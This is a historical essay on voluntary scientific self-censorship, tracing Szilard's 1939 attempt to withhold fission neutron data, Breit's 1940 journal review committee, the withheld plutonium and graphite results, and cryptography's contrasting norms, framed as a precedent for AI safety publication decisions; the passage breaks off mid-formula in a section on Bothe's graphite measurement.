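# Voluntary scientific self-censorship, from nuclear fission to cryptography, as a precedent for AI safety

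## What scientific self-censorship is and how to judge it

Scientific self-censorship is when researchers withhold or delay a result because of the harm it might do, though no law requires them to. Physicists practised it in 1939 and 1940, when the Hungarian refugee Leo Szilard and a few colleagues tried to keep measurements on uranium away from Nazi Germany. From the 1970s, academic cryptographers, who study codes and how to break them, argued with the US government over whether they should do the same. More recently, AI safety researchers have adopted their own secrecy norms, often with the physicists in mind.

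Scientists kept secrets long before 1939, though for other reasons. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), describes the traditional kind, in which a scientist holds back a result until it is ready so that nobody spreads it in distorted form or uses a hint to reach the next result first. This secrecy protects the author and ends with publication, whereas self-censorship is meant to protect other people and may have no end date. Outsiders can't tell the two apart, because they see only that a paper has not appeared. A company's laboratory may well have both motives.

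### Self-censorship, review and classification

Self-censorship resembles two more formal arrangements, prepublication review and classification. In prepublication review, researchers show a paper to an outside body, which can ask them to change it or not publish it. Classification is secrecy that a state imposes and enforces by law, granting clearances to the people it allows to know. The three differ in who decides and in what happens to someone who disagrees. A physicist who defied colleagues by publishing in 1939 risked their anger, while someone who discloses classified information may face prosecution.

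One form of secrecy can turn into the next quite fast. Szilard had persuaded individual authors to hold back papers. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit wrote to journal editors, who agreed to send papers on uranium fission to his committee before printing them. Weart stresses that the government took no part in this. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then gave nuclear secrets their own legal category, Restricted Data. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* treats the Act as a later stage of the same story. In a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, Braut-Hegghammer likewise traces the expansive American system of the Cold War back to the scientists' "self-regulated silence".

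President Obama's executive order on classification, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*, covers only information that the US government owns or controls, or that was produced for it. It does not cover a theorem that a university mathematician proves without government money. Officials who want such a theorem kept secret must use another law or ask the mathematician not to publish it. They still make such requests. According to an Axios article reproduced in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (interstice, 2026), the US government asked AI companies to pause work that might help to break encryption, and it is unclear whether all of them did. A company that agrees to such a request is still censoring itself in the sense used here, even though it is clearly under pressure.

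### Chain reactions and ciphers

The physicists' secret concerned a number. A neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei, can split a uranium nucleus by striking it. This process, called fission, releases energy and a few neutrons. Each of those neutrons may split another nucleus, escape from the material, or be absorbed by an atom that does not split.

In a chain reaction, *k* is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. After *n* rounds, a single fission has led to *k*ⁿ new ones. If *k* is 0.9, a thousand fissions dwindle to about five after fifty rounds. If *k* is exactly 1, the reaction runs at a steady rate, as in a power reactor. If *k* is 2, a single fission leads to about 10²⁴ after eighty rounds, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, eighty rounds take less than a millionth of a second.

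Because some neutrons are always lost, *k* is smaller than the number of neutrons each fission releases. If that number had been below one, no amount or arrangement of uranium could have kept a reaction going, and a fission bomb would have been impossible. Weart reports that in March 1939 the group at Columbia University in New York estimated it at about two. At that value, half of the neutrons would have to split another nucleus, so a chain reaction looked barely possible. The true value is about 2.5, so only two in five have to. A weapon also required uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, or plutonium, an element nobody had discovered in 1939. But a reader could judge from the number whether the remaining work was worth attempting.

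In cryptography, by contrast, the dangerous knowledge is a flaw in a cipher, or method of encryption. Each user puts a short secret value, called the key, into the cipher. One ancient cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the key is that number, so a key of 3 turns BOMB into ERPE. Anyone who knows the method can try all 25 keys in a few minutes. A modern cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, too many to try, so an attacker looks for a flaw that gives a mathematical shortcut to the key or the message. A stolen key exposes one user, who can change it, but a shortcut exposes everyone who relies on the cipher, and replacing a cipher in machines all over the world can take years.

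Cryptography differs from nuclear weapons in that people who learn a cipher is broken can switch to another. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, which compares publication norms across several fields, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out that there is no adequate protection against nuclear weapons, and that a blueprint for a uranium-enrichment centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. Publishing nuclear engineering therefore helps attackers more than defenders. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more, because a fix is usually quick to write and easy to distribute.

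### Information hazards

The general term for what worries researchers in all these fields comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard, or infohazard, is a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes lies and mistakes, though they do harm too.

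Bostrom classifies such hazards by what is revealed. The blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon is a data hazard. The idea that fission could power a bomb is an idea hazard, since a well-prepared developer may need only that to work out the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to facts already in print. Attempts at secrecy can create one, because an adversary who discovers that others are hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable and work harder on it. Secrecy therefore works best when nobody notices it, which is a problem for any scheme that needs many laboratories and journals to agree.

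Calling a result an information hazard does not settle whether to withhold it. Bostrom deliberately did not assess how common or serious the harms from information hazards are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. He acknowledged that in many cases the best response is to carry on as if the hazard did not exist.

### Three questions for every episode

The history of each attempt at secrecy helps answer three questions. Whom did the secrecy keep from learning the science, and for how long? What did the side that kept the secret lose by doing so? Who could check the decision to keep it?

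Shapin (2021), in *Loose Talk*, defines a secret as something that certain people know and certain others "are intended not to know". But the people it actually keeps out may not be the intended ones. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, suspected that classification sometimes hid information better from America's friends than from its potential enemies. It also guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised against counting on more than one year for anything vital. Its members, including Edward Teller, who had pressed for silence alongside Szilard in 1939, based these figures on their experience and judgement, not on a count of cases. Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research during the Second World War, rejected the claim that no secret lasts long, which he said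 "flies in the face of the facts", and gave a wartime method of detecting submarines as his example. *Security Classification of Information*, a manual hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, quotes both opinions and treats secrecy as a way to gain time. That time ends when an adversary makes the discovery independently, when someone lets the secret slip, when a spy or leaker passes it on, or when the state releases it.

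Secrecy delays some adversaries longer than others. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication makes the greatest difference to those who can apply a piece of knowledge but cannot discover it themselves. By the same reasoning, withholding a result does little to slow a rival laboratory of equal skill but may considerably slow a weaker one. A secret may therefore hold against one party and not another, so the later sections consider each party separately.

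Secrecy can harm the people who keep it. The most important harm here is the loss of scrutiny, because errors can stay uncorrected and claims unchecked when outsiders cannot see the work. The Defense Science Board task force warned that classifying technical information can do "far more harm than good by stifling critical discussion and review", and thought that the volume of classified scientific information could profitably shrink by as much as 90 percent. It noted that the American lead in microwave electronics and computing grew greatly after the government released its wartime research in 1946, and that work on peaceful reactors sped up after a similar release in the mid-1950s. Other things also changed in those years, so these comparisons support the point but don't prove it. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a 1982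 National Academy of Sciences review similarly concluded that "security through secrecy" would chill science and eventually weaken American security itself. Secrecy can also hurt individual careers. Szilard proposed extra salary for young physicists who gave up publications, because they had not yet made a name for themselves.

A decision to withhold research is hardest to check where secrecy is least formal. If a single author decides not to publish a paper, nobody else may learn of the decision. A review committee adds a second opinion, usually from people who already share the author's worries. Classification has written rules and accountable officials, but the public cannot see the information and so cannot tell whether the rules were applied sensibly. Bostrom takes information hazards seriously, but observes that restrictions on information have often served special interests and that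 outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders ask for protection from scrutiny. Shevlane and Dafoe, who favour more caution about publishing AI research, concede that openness lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on, and that outsiders cannot hold laboratories to account without this knowledge.

### Why hindsight is a poor guide

Even after eighty years, it is hard to tell whether the physicists were right to keep their work secret. If a secret held and no disaster followed, the secrecy may have prevented one, or there may never have been any danger. A secret that eventually got out may still have delayed others by months that mattered.

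Judging whether self-censorship mattered can take a lot of guesswork, as a case from 1940 shows. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson found at Columbia that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish the value. Later that year, German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbed too many. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. Weart writes that publication "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. That would have required the Germans to read the American figure, trust it over their own, and then get much further with carbon than they did with deuterium, all of which is plausible but impossible to test.

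Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for what an adversary would have learned even without publication, whether by independent discovery, from other adversaries or from another group's paper. They advise researchers who are deciding whether to publish to disregard the argument that someone else soon will, and to ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. That may be sound advice for researchers, but historians have to estimate counterfactual possession to judge what a particular act of self-censorship achieved.

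Judgements of self-censorship also depend on where the account ends. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, presents a case study of Szilard in which his secrecy effort largely ends when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie declines to suppress a paper. Weart calls that refusal a disastrous failure for Szilard, but continues to Breit's committee a year later and concludes that late may be "far better than never". The evidence is also skewed, because historians can study only the secrets that somebody leaked, released or rediscovered.

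### A precedent for both sides

AI safety researchers cite these episodes because the physicists, like them, were a small group who foresaw a danger before governments took it seriously and had to decide for themselves what to publish. *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026), which tests how AI models handle dangerous discoveries, opens with Szilard's secret patent on the chain reaction. Critics point to leaks, rediscoveries and insiders whom nobody could check in the same episodes. Cryptographers add their own field's experience. When Google withheld the details of a quantum computing attack on common encryption in 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* compared the decision to that of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who in 1940 calculated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need and did not publish. The cryptography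 and security experts he most respected rejected the comparison and told him that, after decades of experience, "the answer is that you publish".

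## Szilard's attempt to withhold fission results in 1939

By the time physicists learned of fission, Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions for five years. The US Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard* traces the idea to September 1933, when he was crossing a London street. He realised that an element that emitted more than one neutron for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction, and might make a bomb possible. He began applying for several British patents in the spring of 1934, and later assigned the one on chain reactions to the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, so that nobody would publish it.

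A patent normally makes an invention public, but a British law of 1907 allowed inventors to assign weapons patents to the Crown in secret. Weart sees Szilard's patent as an attempt to control how others used his work. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein emphasizes Szilard's search for funding. He thinks Szilard never expected a patent to stop the Germans, and wanted British officials to look at the idea closely enough to pay for research, though they did not pay for any.

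In 1935 Szilard also suggested a pact to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford. Physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries would share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, suspected him of wanting to make money from the patents, and found secrecy alien to science. They were right about the reaction, since Szilard hoped to produce it first with beryllium and then with indium, and neither works. Wellerstein thinks people had some reason to see him as "kind of a crank" at the time. On 21 December 1938 Szilard gave up and asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Five weeks later he cancelled the request by telegram, because he had learned that the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had split uranium.

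### Fermi's ten per cent

Fission could sustain a chain reaction only if it released neutrons, and in January 1939 nobody had yet observed any. If it did release them, Szilard wanted to keep that from the Germans. He thought two people were especially likely to look for the neutrons: Fermi, who had just reached Columbia as a refugee from Fascist Italy, and Joliot-Curie in Paris, who then signed himself Joliot. But Szilard spent a week or more in bed with a fever, and meanwhile Fermi talked about chain reactions at a private meeting in Washington. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard compared the secret at this point to a cat in a bag with its tail "sticking out".

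Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, passed on Szilard's request for secrecy, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard went to ask him why, Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". Szilard thought they both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the danger, while he himself took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. Fermi also believed scientists had a moral duty to publish.

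Some of Fermi's colleagues were more cautious. On 27 January John Dunning, whose group at Columbia had just detected the energy of fission, wrote in his notebook that they had agreed to keep it "rigorously quiet" because of what it might mean internationally. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, comment that there was by then "no chance of suppressing such information", since scientists often make the same discovery independently. Fission was on the front page of a Washington newspaper on 28 January, and by 11 February a popular science magazine had connected it with explosives, although nobody had yet measured the neutrons it released.

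### A letter that asked for nothing

Szilard wrote on 2 February 1939 to Joliot, who had earlier offered him the use of a high-voltage accelerator for an experiment (Joliot, 1937). He warned that neutrons from fission might make a chain reaction possible, and with it bombs that would be extremely dangerous "in the hands of certain governments". He said that physicists in New York were discussing whether to keep such results out of the journals but had not reached a conclusion, and that he would cable Joliot if they did.

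Szilard recalled in his reminiscences that he had told Joliot nobody should publish if fission released neutrons. The letter he sent was much weaker and did not ask Joliot to withhold anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, but did not mention secrecy. No cable followed for weeks. Joliot's collaborator Lew Kowarski later recalled that the Paris group, assuming the Americans had dropped the idea, "simply published".

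### The Columbia experiments and the talk with Bohr

On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn looked for neutrons released by fission. Szilard had borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend to rent a gram of radium, which they put inside a block of beryllium. Gamma rays from the radium made the beryllium give off slow neutrons, and these split uranium nuclei. Fission neutrons would be fast, so a detector that responded only to fast neutrons could tell them apart from those of the source. Szilard and Zinn detected them in a single afternoon. Fermi's team had trouble at first because its own source emitted fast neutrons, but it borrowed Szilard's and confirmed the result by a different method. These experiments produced the Columbia estimate of about two neutrons per fission. Szilard remembered thinking that night that "the world was headed for grief".

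German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia on 15 March. The next day the two teams mailed their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to establish the date of their discovery. They asked the editor to delay printing while they decided whether to keep the results secret. A few days later Szilard, Fermi and Edward Teller met in Washington. Szilard and Teller argued for withholding the papers. Fermi still wanted to publish, but he deferred to the majority and agreed to ask for an indefinite delay.

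Szilard and his friends also needed the support of Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, one of the most influential in the field. While Bohr was visiting Princeton, Szilard, Teller and Eugene Wigner met him in Wigner's office and tried to persuade him that physicists should continue fission research but hide the results from the Nazis. Bohr thought a bomb was impractical because it would need the rare isotope uranium-235, and separating enough of it would require turning a whole country into a factory. He also objected to any secrecy in physics on principle, having spent decades building an international community whose members could read and correct one another's work. In *A negative influence by Bohr and working in secret*, Teller recalled Bohr warning them that "secrecy never worked and never will work".

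Teller told this story in 1996 and placed the meeting at Stanford, so his wording may not be exact. Bohr helped despite his opposition. Weart quotes a letter Bohr drafted to his institute in Copenhagen, asking colleagues to publish nothing on the subject until they had cabled him their results and received an answer, though he apparently did not send it right away. Bohr was also nearly right about the factory. The United States eventually spent $2 billion on the bomb, which hardly anyone in 1939 could imagine a government doing.

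The group was willing to share the work with the American government. Wigner thought the matter too serious for physicists to handle alone, and in March Fermi went to Washington to brief naval officers. The Navy asked him to keep it informed and left the physicists to decide what to publish.

### Why Joliot refused

Fermi soon changed his mind again. On 18 March, *Nature* had published a note in which Joliot, Kowarski and Hans Halban reported that fission releases neutrons, and Fermi concluded that there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released. He also thought Columbia could put pressure on Paris by staying silent, since Joliot would be unable to read Columbia's results while Columbia could still read his. They left the decision on whether to publish to George Pegram, the head of the physics department, who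 took several weeks to make it.

Szilard's friends used the time to organise a proper agreement. On 31 March the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled his friend Halban the terms. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, and the journals would delay printing until it was certain no harm would follow. In the meantime, cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Weisskopf also cabled Patrick Blackett, a leading British physicist, and Wigner wrote to Paul Dirac in Cambridge. Wigner admitted that American scientists might damage their own interests if they alone kept quiet.

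The response to the plan was surprisingly good. Blackett and his colleague John Cockcroft supported it and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. The editor of the *Physical Review* and a rival group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington also supported it. The plan mainly lacked the agreement of the French.

Joliot and his two collaborators cabled on about 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". They had learned that the American news agency Science Service had told the press in February about neutrons observed by Richard Roberts of the Carnegie group. Szilard replied that Roberts's result was harmless. It concerned delayed neutrons, which the fragments of a split nucleus give off seconds later, in numbers too small to sustain a chain reaction. The Carnegie group had also promised to withhold future papers. Joliot answered within a day or two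 that he favoured publishing now.

The official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, says that Joliot refused "apparently" because of a single letter already printed in the *Physical Review*. That misunderstanding surely contributed. In March Science Service had described the French discovery as a confirmation of Roberts's work, so the Paris group had reason to think that Americans were publishing and taking the credit. But Joliot still refused after Szilard explained the mistake, so it cannot have been his only reason.

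On 19 April Joliot wrote to Szilard to explain himself. He said he understood Szilard's fears and agreed with the principle of a pact. He said his only reasons were that other people were also working on the question, that scientific journals and newspapers had already explained what fission might do, and that an effective agreement would have to cover every laboratory capable of the research.

Joliot's colleagues later remembered several more reasons for his refusal, which Weart collected. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy. The group found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, which as far as they knew was the project of two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, the Paris group might lose both the credit and the money it needed to develop nuclear power. They also doubted that manuscripts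 passing between four countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands. These recollections may be influenced by hindsight, but they probably come closer to the full explanation, since Joliot was unlikely to mention his funding when turning down a request about bombs.

Weart suggests that the French might have taken the scheme more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. Under the scheme, journals would record the date of each discovery, which formally protected priority. But a dated, unpublished manuscript would not have helped Joliot raise money, and nobody could tell him when it would be printed.

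In his notes, *America 1938 through November 1940* (1967), Szilard blames Joliot's publication and refusal for the collapse of the attempt. His reminiscences suggest that it was also failing at Columbia. Rabi had discovered that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist at the University of Illinois, knew about the Columbia results, and concluded that they had leaked. In fact, Szilard himself had told Goldhaber and sworn him to secrecy. According to Szilard, Pegram decided to publish because of this mistake. Rabi had also warned Szilard that he was the only one in the Columbia group who wanted silence, and that his position there would become impossible if he held out. Szilard could not easily ignore the warning because he was a guest with three months' permission to use the laboratory. The *Physical Review* printed the Columbia papers on 15 April.

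### What the Paris paper set off

A week later, on 22 April, *Nature* published the Paris group's estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission. This was too high by about one, whereas Columbia's estimate had been too low. At 3.5, fewer than three neutrons in ten would have to split another nucleus to sustain a chain reaction, so the estimate that attracted the most attention made one look easier than it was.

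Badash and colleagues describe how quickly the Germans reacted. Within days Wilhelm Hanle gave a talk in Göttingen on a "uranium burner", and his superior, Georg Joos, wrote to the education ministry. The ministry held a conference on 29 April, which decided to secure all the uranium in Germany, and the official in charge banned exports of uranium compounds. On 24 April two chemists in Hamburg, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, wrote separately to the War Office about a possible explosive. By the summer the German army had its own office for nuclear research. Badash and colleagues say no other world power had a military office devoted solely to fission when the war began.

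In Britain, the physicist George Thomson decided the government needed to know. By 26 April a minister was asking the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain Belgium's uranium. The Belgian company had little in stock, but its president promised to report any unusual interest. In the Soviet Union, the physicist Igor Tamm reportedly told students that the discovery meant a bomb could destroy a city out to a radius of perhaps ten kilometres. Weart thinks the French work may also have prompted Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet bomb project, and others to write to the Soviet Academy of Sciences about uranium. He is less certain of this than of the German and British reactions.

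### The arithmetic of a pact

Joliot worried that somebody would break the agreement, and a simple calculation shows how a pact can be fragile even if every member is fairly trustworthy. Suppose that six groups join and that each independently keeps silent with probability 0.9. The probability that all six do so is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. With twelve groups it falls to about 28%. For a 90% chance that all six keep silent, each would have to be about 98% reliable.

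These figures assume that each group decides independently. If so, only one of the six groups would publish in about three-quarters of failures. But once a result is in print, the other groups have nothing left to protect and lose credit by waiting, so they will probably publish too. The chance that all six stay quiet is still 53%, but if one publishes, the rest usually follow.

Each group's decision also depends on what it expects the others to do. A member of this pact who plans to keep silent faces a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one of the other five will publish, and may decide to publish first. If such doubts lower each member's chance of keeping silent from 90% to 80%, the chance that all six keep silent drops to 26%, and the risk facing each member rises to 67%, which gives them even more reason to publish. Confidence can spread in the same way, so a public commitment from someone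 like Bohr might have made every other laboratory more willing to wait.

In 1939, Fermi abandoned silence when he learned of Joliot's first paper. Joliot pointed to the publicity about Roberts, and Pegram relied on a leak that had not occurred. In two of these cases the evidence that others had disclosed results was weak, but it was enough to end the silence. The French and Fermi also overestimated the competition. According to Weart, only Paris and Columbia were then carrying out this kind of experiment. A pact between those two groups might therefore have kept the number of neutrons secret for a while, with an 81% chance on the same assumptions. But Joliot believed he needed the agreement of every capable laboratory in the world.

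### Would silence have delayed anyone?

Weart says the scheme came "within an inch of success" and blames the April paper for setting off official research in Germany and Britain. Badash and colleagues sound more fatalistic, but when they say there was no chance of suppression, they mean the discovery of fission in January. They also say the April paper spurred the Germans to act. Both accounts are compatible with the view that physicists could not have hidden fission but might for some time have hidden the number of neutrons it releases.

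A successful pact would probably have delayed the German programme by some months at most, though the length is hard to estimate. Few laboratories were equipped for the experiment, which required ingenuity and a powerful radioactive source. But the Paris group had already announced in March that fission released neutrons, so any good physicist knew what to measure next. German scientists were publishing too. In June Siegfried Flügge, who worked at a chemistry institute in Berlin, calculated in a review of fission research that a large enough mass of uranium would react completely in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Since the German programme never produced a bomb, the delay might have made no difference to the war.

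The pact would have treated Britain differently by sending the manuscripts to British laboratories. Without the pact, the April paper gave British research only a brief push. By September the government's scientific advisers doubted that a bomb was possible, and the work nearly stopped. Frisch and Peierls's unpublished calculation revived it in 1940.

Wellerstein credits the campaign with "a modest amount of success" because Szilard persuaded American, British and Danish physicists. He considers it Szilard's most important contribution in this period, ahead of the patent and the letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard drafted and Albert Einstein signed that August. In his view, the campaign made physicists think concretely about weapons and secrecy and prepared them for the publication review that followed.

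Szilard, who had not given up, wrote to Joliot on 5 July that "the really dangerous questions have so far not been raised", and that physicists might still be able to stop certain publications later, as "a sort of second line of defense". He was right that the most dangerous questions lay ahead. In the spring of 1939 physicists imagined a bomb as tons of ordinary uranium, which would not have worked. That June Peierls hesitated to publish a paper on critical mass, the amount of material that a chain reaction needs, because he did not want to draw attention to the subject. He published it after concluding that a chain reaction in ordinary uranium was very unlikely and that nobody was likely to separate enough uranium-235.

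## The physicists' censorship of 1940 and the German programme

When war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission and on anything else of likely military interest. American physicists, whose country was neutral, mostly kept publishing. Szilard hoped that the uranium committee President Roosevelt had appointed in response to Einstein's letter would take charge of secrecy, but it did very little. Weart reports that in April 1940 an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the physicists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary themselves, without government action.

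In February Szilard had already sent the *Physical Review* a long paper of his own, showing that a reactor of uranium and graphite would probably work, and had asked the editor, John Tate, not to print it until further notice. He recalled that he meant to publish it unless the government asked him not to and took some action on uranium, so he was holding it back to press the government to act as well as out of caution. In April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back his doctoral thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons, which was already in proof.

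### Breit's committee

Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, had talked at length with Szilard and Wigner about secrecy. He had just joined the National Academy of Sciences, and that spring he proposed to its research council that a committee should control what American journals published on fission. *Gregory Breit* (Weart, 1975) records his recollection that some at the meeting were sceptical, including the physicist Lee DuBridge, who later admitted to Breit that he had been wrong. The council created a committee for all fields of possible military interest and put Breit in charge of a subcommittee on uranium, which he described as dealing with isotopes to avoid naming the metal.

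The subcommittee included Wigner, Pegram and the chemist Harold Urey. Szilard had campaigned longest for the secrecy it achieved, but he was not a member, and Breit remembered that there was some prejudice against him. Breit consulted people he trusted, none of whom had an official clearance. He had trouble over the physicist Hans Bethe because somebody in a high position thought Bethe unreliable. People were judged by personal reputation rather than by the background checks used later.

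According to Smyth, an editor who was unsure whether to print a paper sent a copy to Breit, who usually circulated it to the members and then told the editor what they had decided. They let some papers through as harmless and kept others out of print, but passed those to a limited number of researchers who needed them. The reviewers were fellow physicists, and an author or editor who ignored them would have broken no law.

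To compensate authors for the delay, Breit also told editors that he expected to publish the papers eventually, in a book or some other form, with each paper's original date and an acknowledgement of its author's public spirit. Szilard's 1939 plan had also recorded dates, but it had no committee to look after the papers until they could be published.

### Why the second attempt held

Breit wrote to the editors while German troops were pursuing the defeated French army. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the cyclotron laboratory at Berkeley, replied that six months earlier he would have opposed the plan, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". Szilard's attempt the year before had failed because Joliot declined to join, and the fall of France removed that obstacle. Halban and Kowarski escaped to England, where physicists already kept fission work secret. In the United States,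 Smyth notes, nearly all work on the chain reaction was by then at Columbia, so Breit needed far fewer laboratories to cooperate.

A central referee made each author's reliability less important. In the earlier calculation for the 1939 pact, six groups had only a 53% chance of all keeping silent. Suppose a referee stops nine in ten of the papers that would otherwise appear. Each group's chance of publishing falls from 10% to 1%, and the chance that nothing appears rises to 0.99⁶, or about 94%. Such a check was practical because nearly every important American physics paper went through Tate's office. It also gave authors less reason to rush, because the referee would probably stop a rival's paper too.

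Funding also affected decisions about secrecy. Joliot's group had feared that it would lose funding for nuclear power if it did not publish. From November 1940, Columbia had a $40,000 government contract for its chain-reaction work, and the officials who funded it could learn the results without journal publication.

Smyth congratulates American scientists on their "complete cooperation" and says the arrangement was still nominally in effect in June 1945. That overstates how long self-censorship was tested, because war work soon absorbed most physicists and left the committee with hardly any papers to judge. The silence was also no secret. TIME reported the "voluntary censorship" of scientific journals and noted that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it now came out once a month instead of twice. A Soviet physicist later drew conclusions from the missing papers.

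### Neptunium and plutonium

The most important papers the physicists withheld concerned a second route to a bomb. More than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which is useless as a bomb material. But when a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it decays into neptunium and then into plutonium, which splits as readily as uranium-235. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can separate the two, whereas separating uranium-235 from the chemically identical uranium-238 takes enormous effort.

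In late May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper that predicted this sequence and suggested that the new element would undergo fission. Turner thought the idea too speculative to do harm. He also complained that he could not see the principle behind the secrecy, since newspapers had just reported work on separating uranium isotopes. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, which implied that an official effort was under way, and Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay publication.

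The journal's 15 June issue then carried a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons. They had completed the first step of Turner's sequence without connecting it to fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the publication, and Weart thinks the protests helped settle the argument in favour of secrecy.

The leak seems to have done little damage. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, says the countries with the most to learn from the neptunium paper apparently did not notice it. Soviet physicists read it only in 1943, after hearing about plutonium by other means. Silence about Turner's idea also achieved little against Germany. According to Ord, German scientists had the idea of a plutonium bomb in July 1940, about two months after Turner. They later isolated neptunium and even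 published the discovery in 1942, but lacked a neutron source strong enough to make detectable plutonium.

At Berkeley, Glenn Seaborg, McMillan and two colleagues found signs of plutonium by bombarding uranium with deuterons, the nuclei of heavy hydrogen. The *Physical Review* received their letter, *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, 1946), on 28 January 1941. Seaborg and two of the others sent a second letter in March that confirmed the discovery. Both appeared in April 1946. According to a note printed with the first, it was "voluntarily withheld from publication until the end of the war". Seaborg and McMillan shared a Nobel Prize in 1951, so the promise to protect their priority held.

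Nobody had settled in advance who would decide when to publish. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reproduces the letters in which Tate tried to find out. In March 1946 he proposed to print 18 withheld papers and gave Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, a chance to stop him. Condon thought further delay would harm research, but wanted Tate to check first because of the "spy scare hysteria" of the time. Richard Tolman, who had just stepped down as head of the bomb project's declassification committee, advised that the papers belonged to their authors and that the law did not oblige anyone to ask permission. He added that a prudent editor would still seek advice, if only because of the Espionage Act. Tate himself thought the papers contained nothing that was not already indicated in the Smyth report. The surviving letters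 do not show whether he consulted anyone else.

### What Fermi measured

The graphite measurement is the most famous result the physicists withheld, and the one historians disagree about most. Fission releases fast neutrons, but slow ones are much better at splitting uranium-235. A reactor that runs on natural uranium therefore needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons through repeated collisions with its nuclei and absorbs very few of them. Ordinary water slows neutrons well but absorbs too many, which left heavy water, made with deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen, and graphite, a form of carbon.

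Physicists express the chance that a nucleus will scatter or absorb a neutron as a cross section, the nucleus's effective target area, measured in barns (10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, use modern simulations to put carbon's cross section at 4.93 barns for scattering and 0.00315 barns for absorption. A slow neutron in pure carbon therefore scatters about 1,500 times, on average, before a nucleus absorbs it. Boron, a common impurity in graphite, absorbs neutrons so strongly that five boron atoms per million carbon atoms double the absorption.

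In April 1940 Anderson and Fermi tested about four tons of commercial graphite at Columbia and calculated that carbon's cross-section for absorbing neutrons was only 3.0 millibarns. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi "really lost his temper". Pegram, who had decided in favour of publishing a year earlier, took Szilard's side, and Fermi gave way.

Park and colleagues argue that Fermi's figure was nearly right only by accident. His graphite was impure and should have given more than 5 millibarns, but flaws in the method made the absorption look smaller. When the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9 millibarns.

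### What Bothe measured

Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested graphite at Heidelberg for the German army's uranium research. They reported the result on 20 January 1941 in *Die Absorption thermischer Neutronen in Elektrografit* (Bothe and Jensen, 1941). They used electrographite from Siemens, probably the purest carbon made in bulk in Germany. They built a sphere of it 110 centimetres across, put a neutron source in the centre and lowered the sphere into water. The water slowed neutrons, and some diffused back into the graphite. Bothe and Jensen compared runs with and without a layer of cadmium, which blocks slow neutrons, to see how quickly the graphite absorbed them.

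The result was a diffusion length *L*, a measure of how far slow neutrons spread before absorption, of 36 centimetres. Theory had predicted 61. The absorption cross section follows from the formula

σₐ = 1 / (3*N*²σₛ*L*²),

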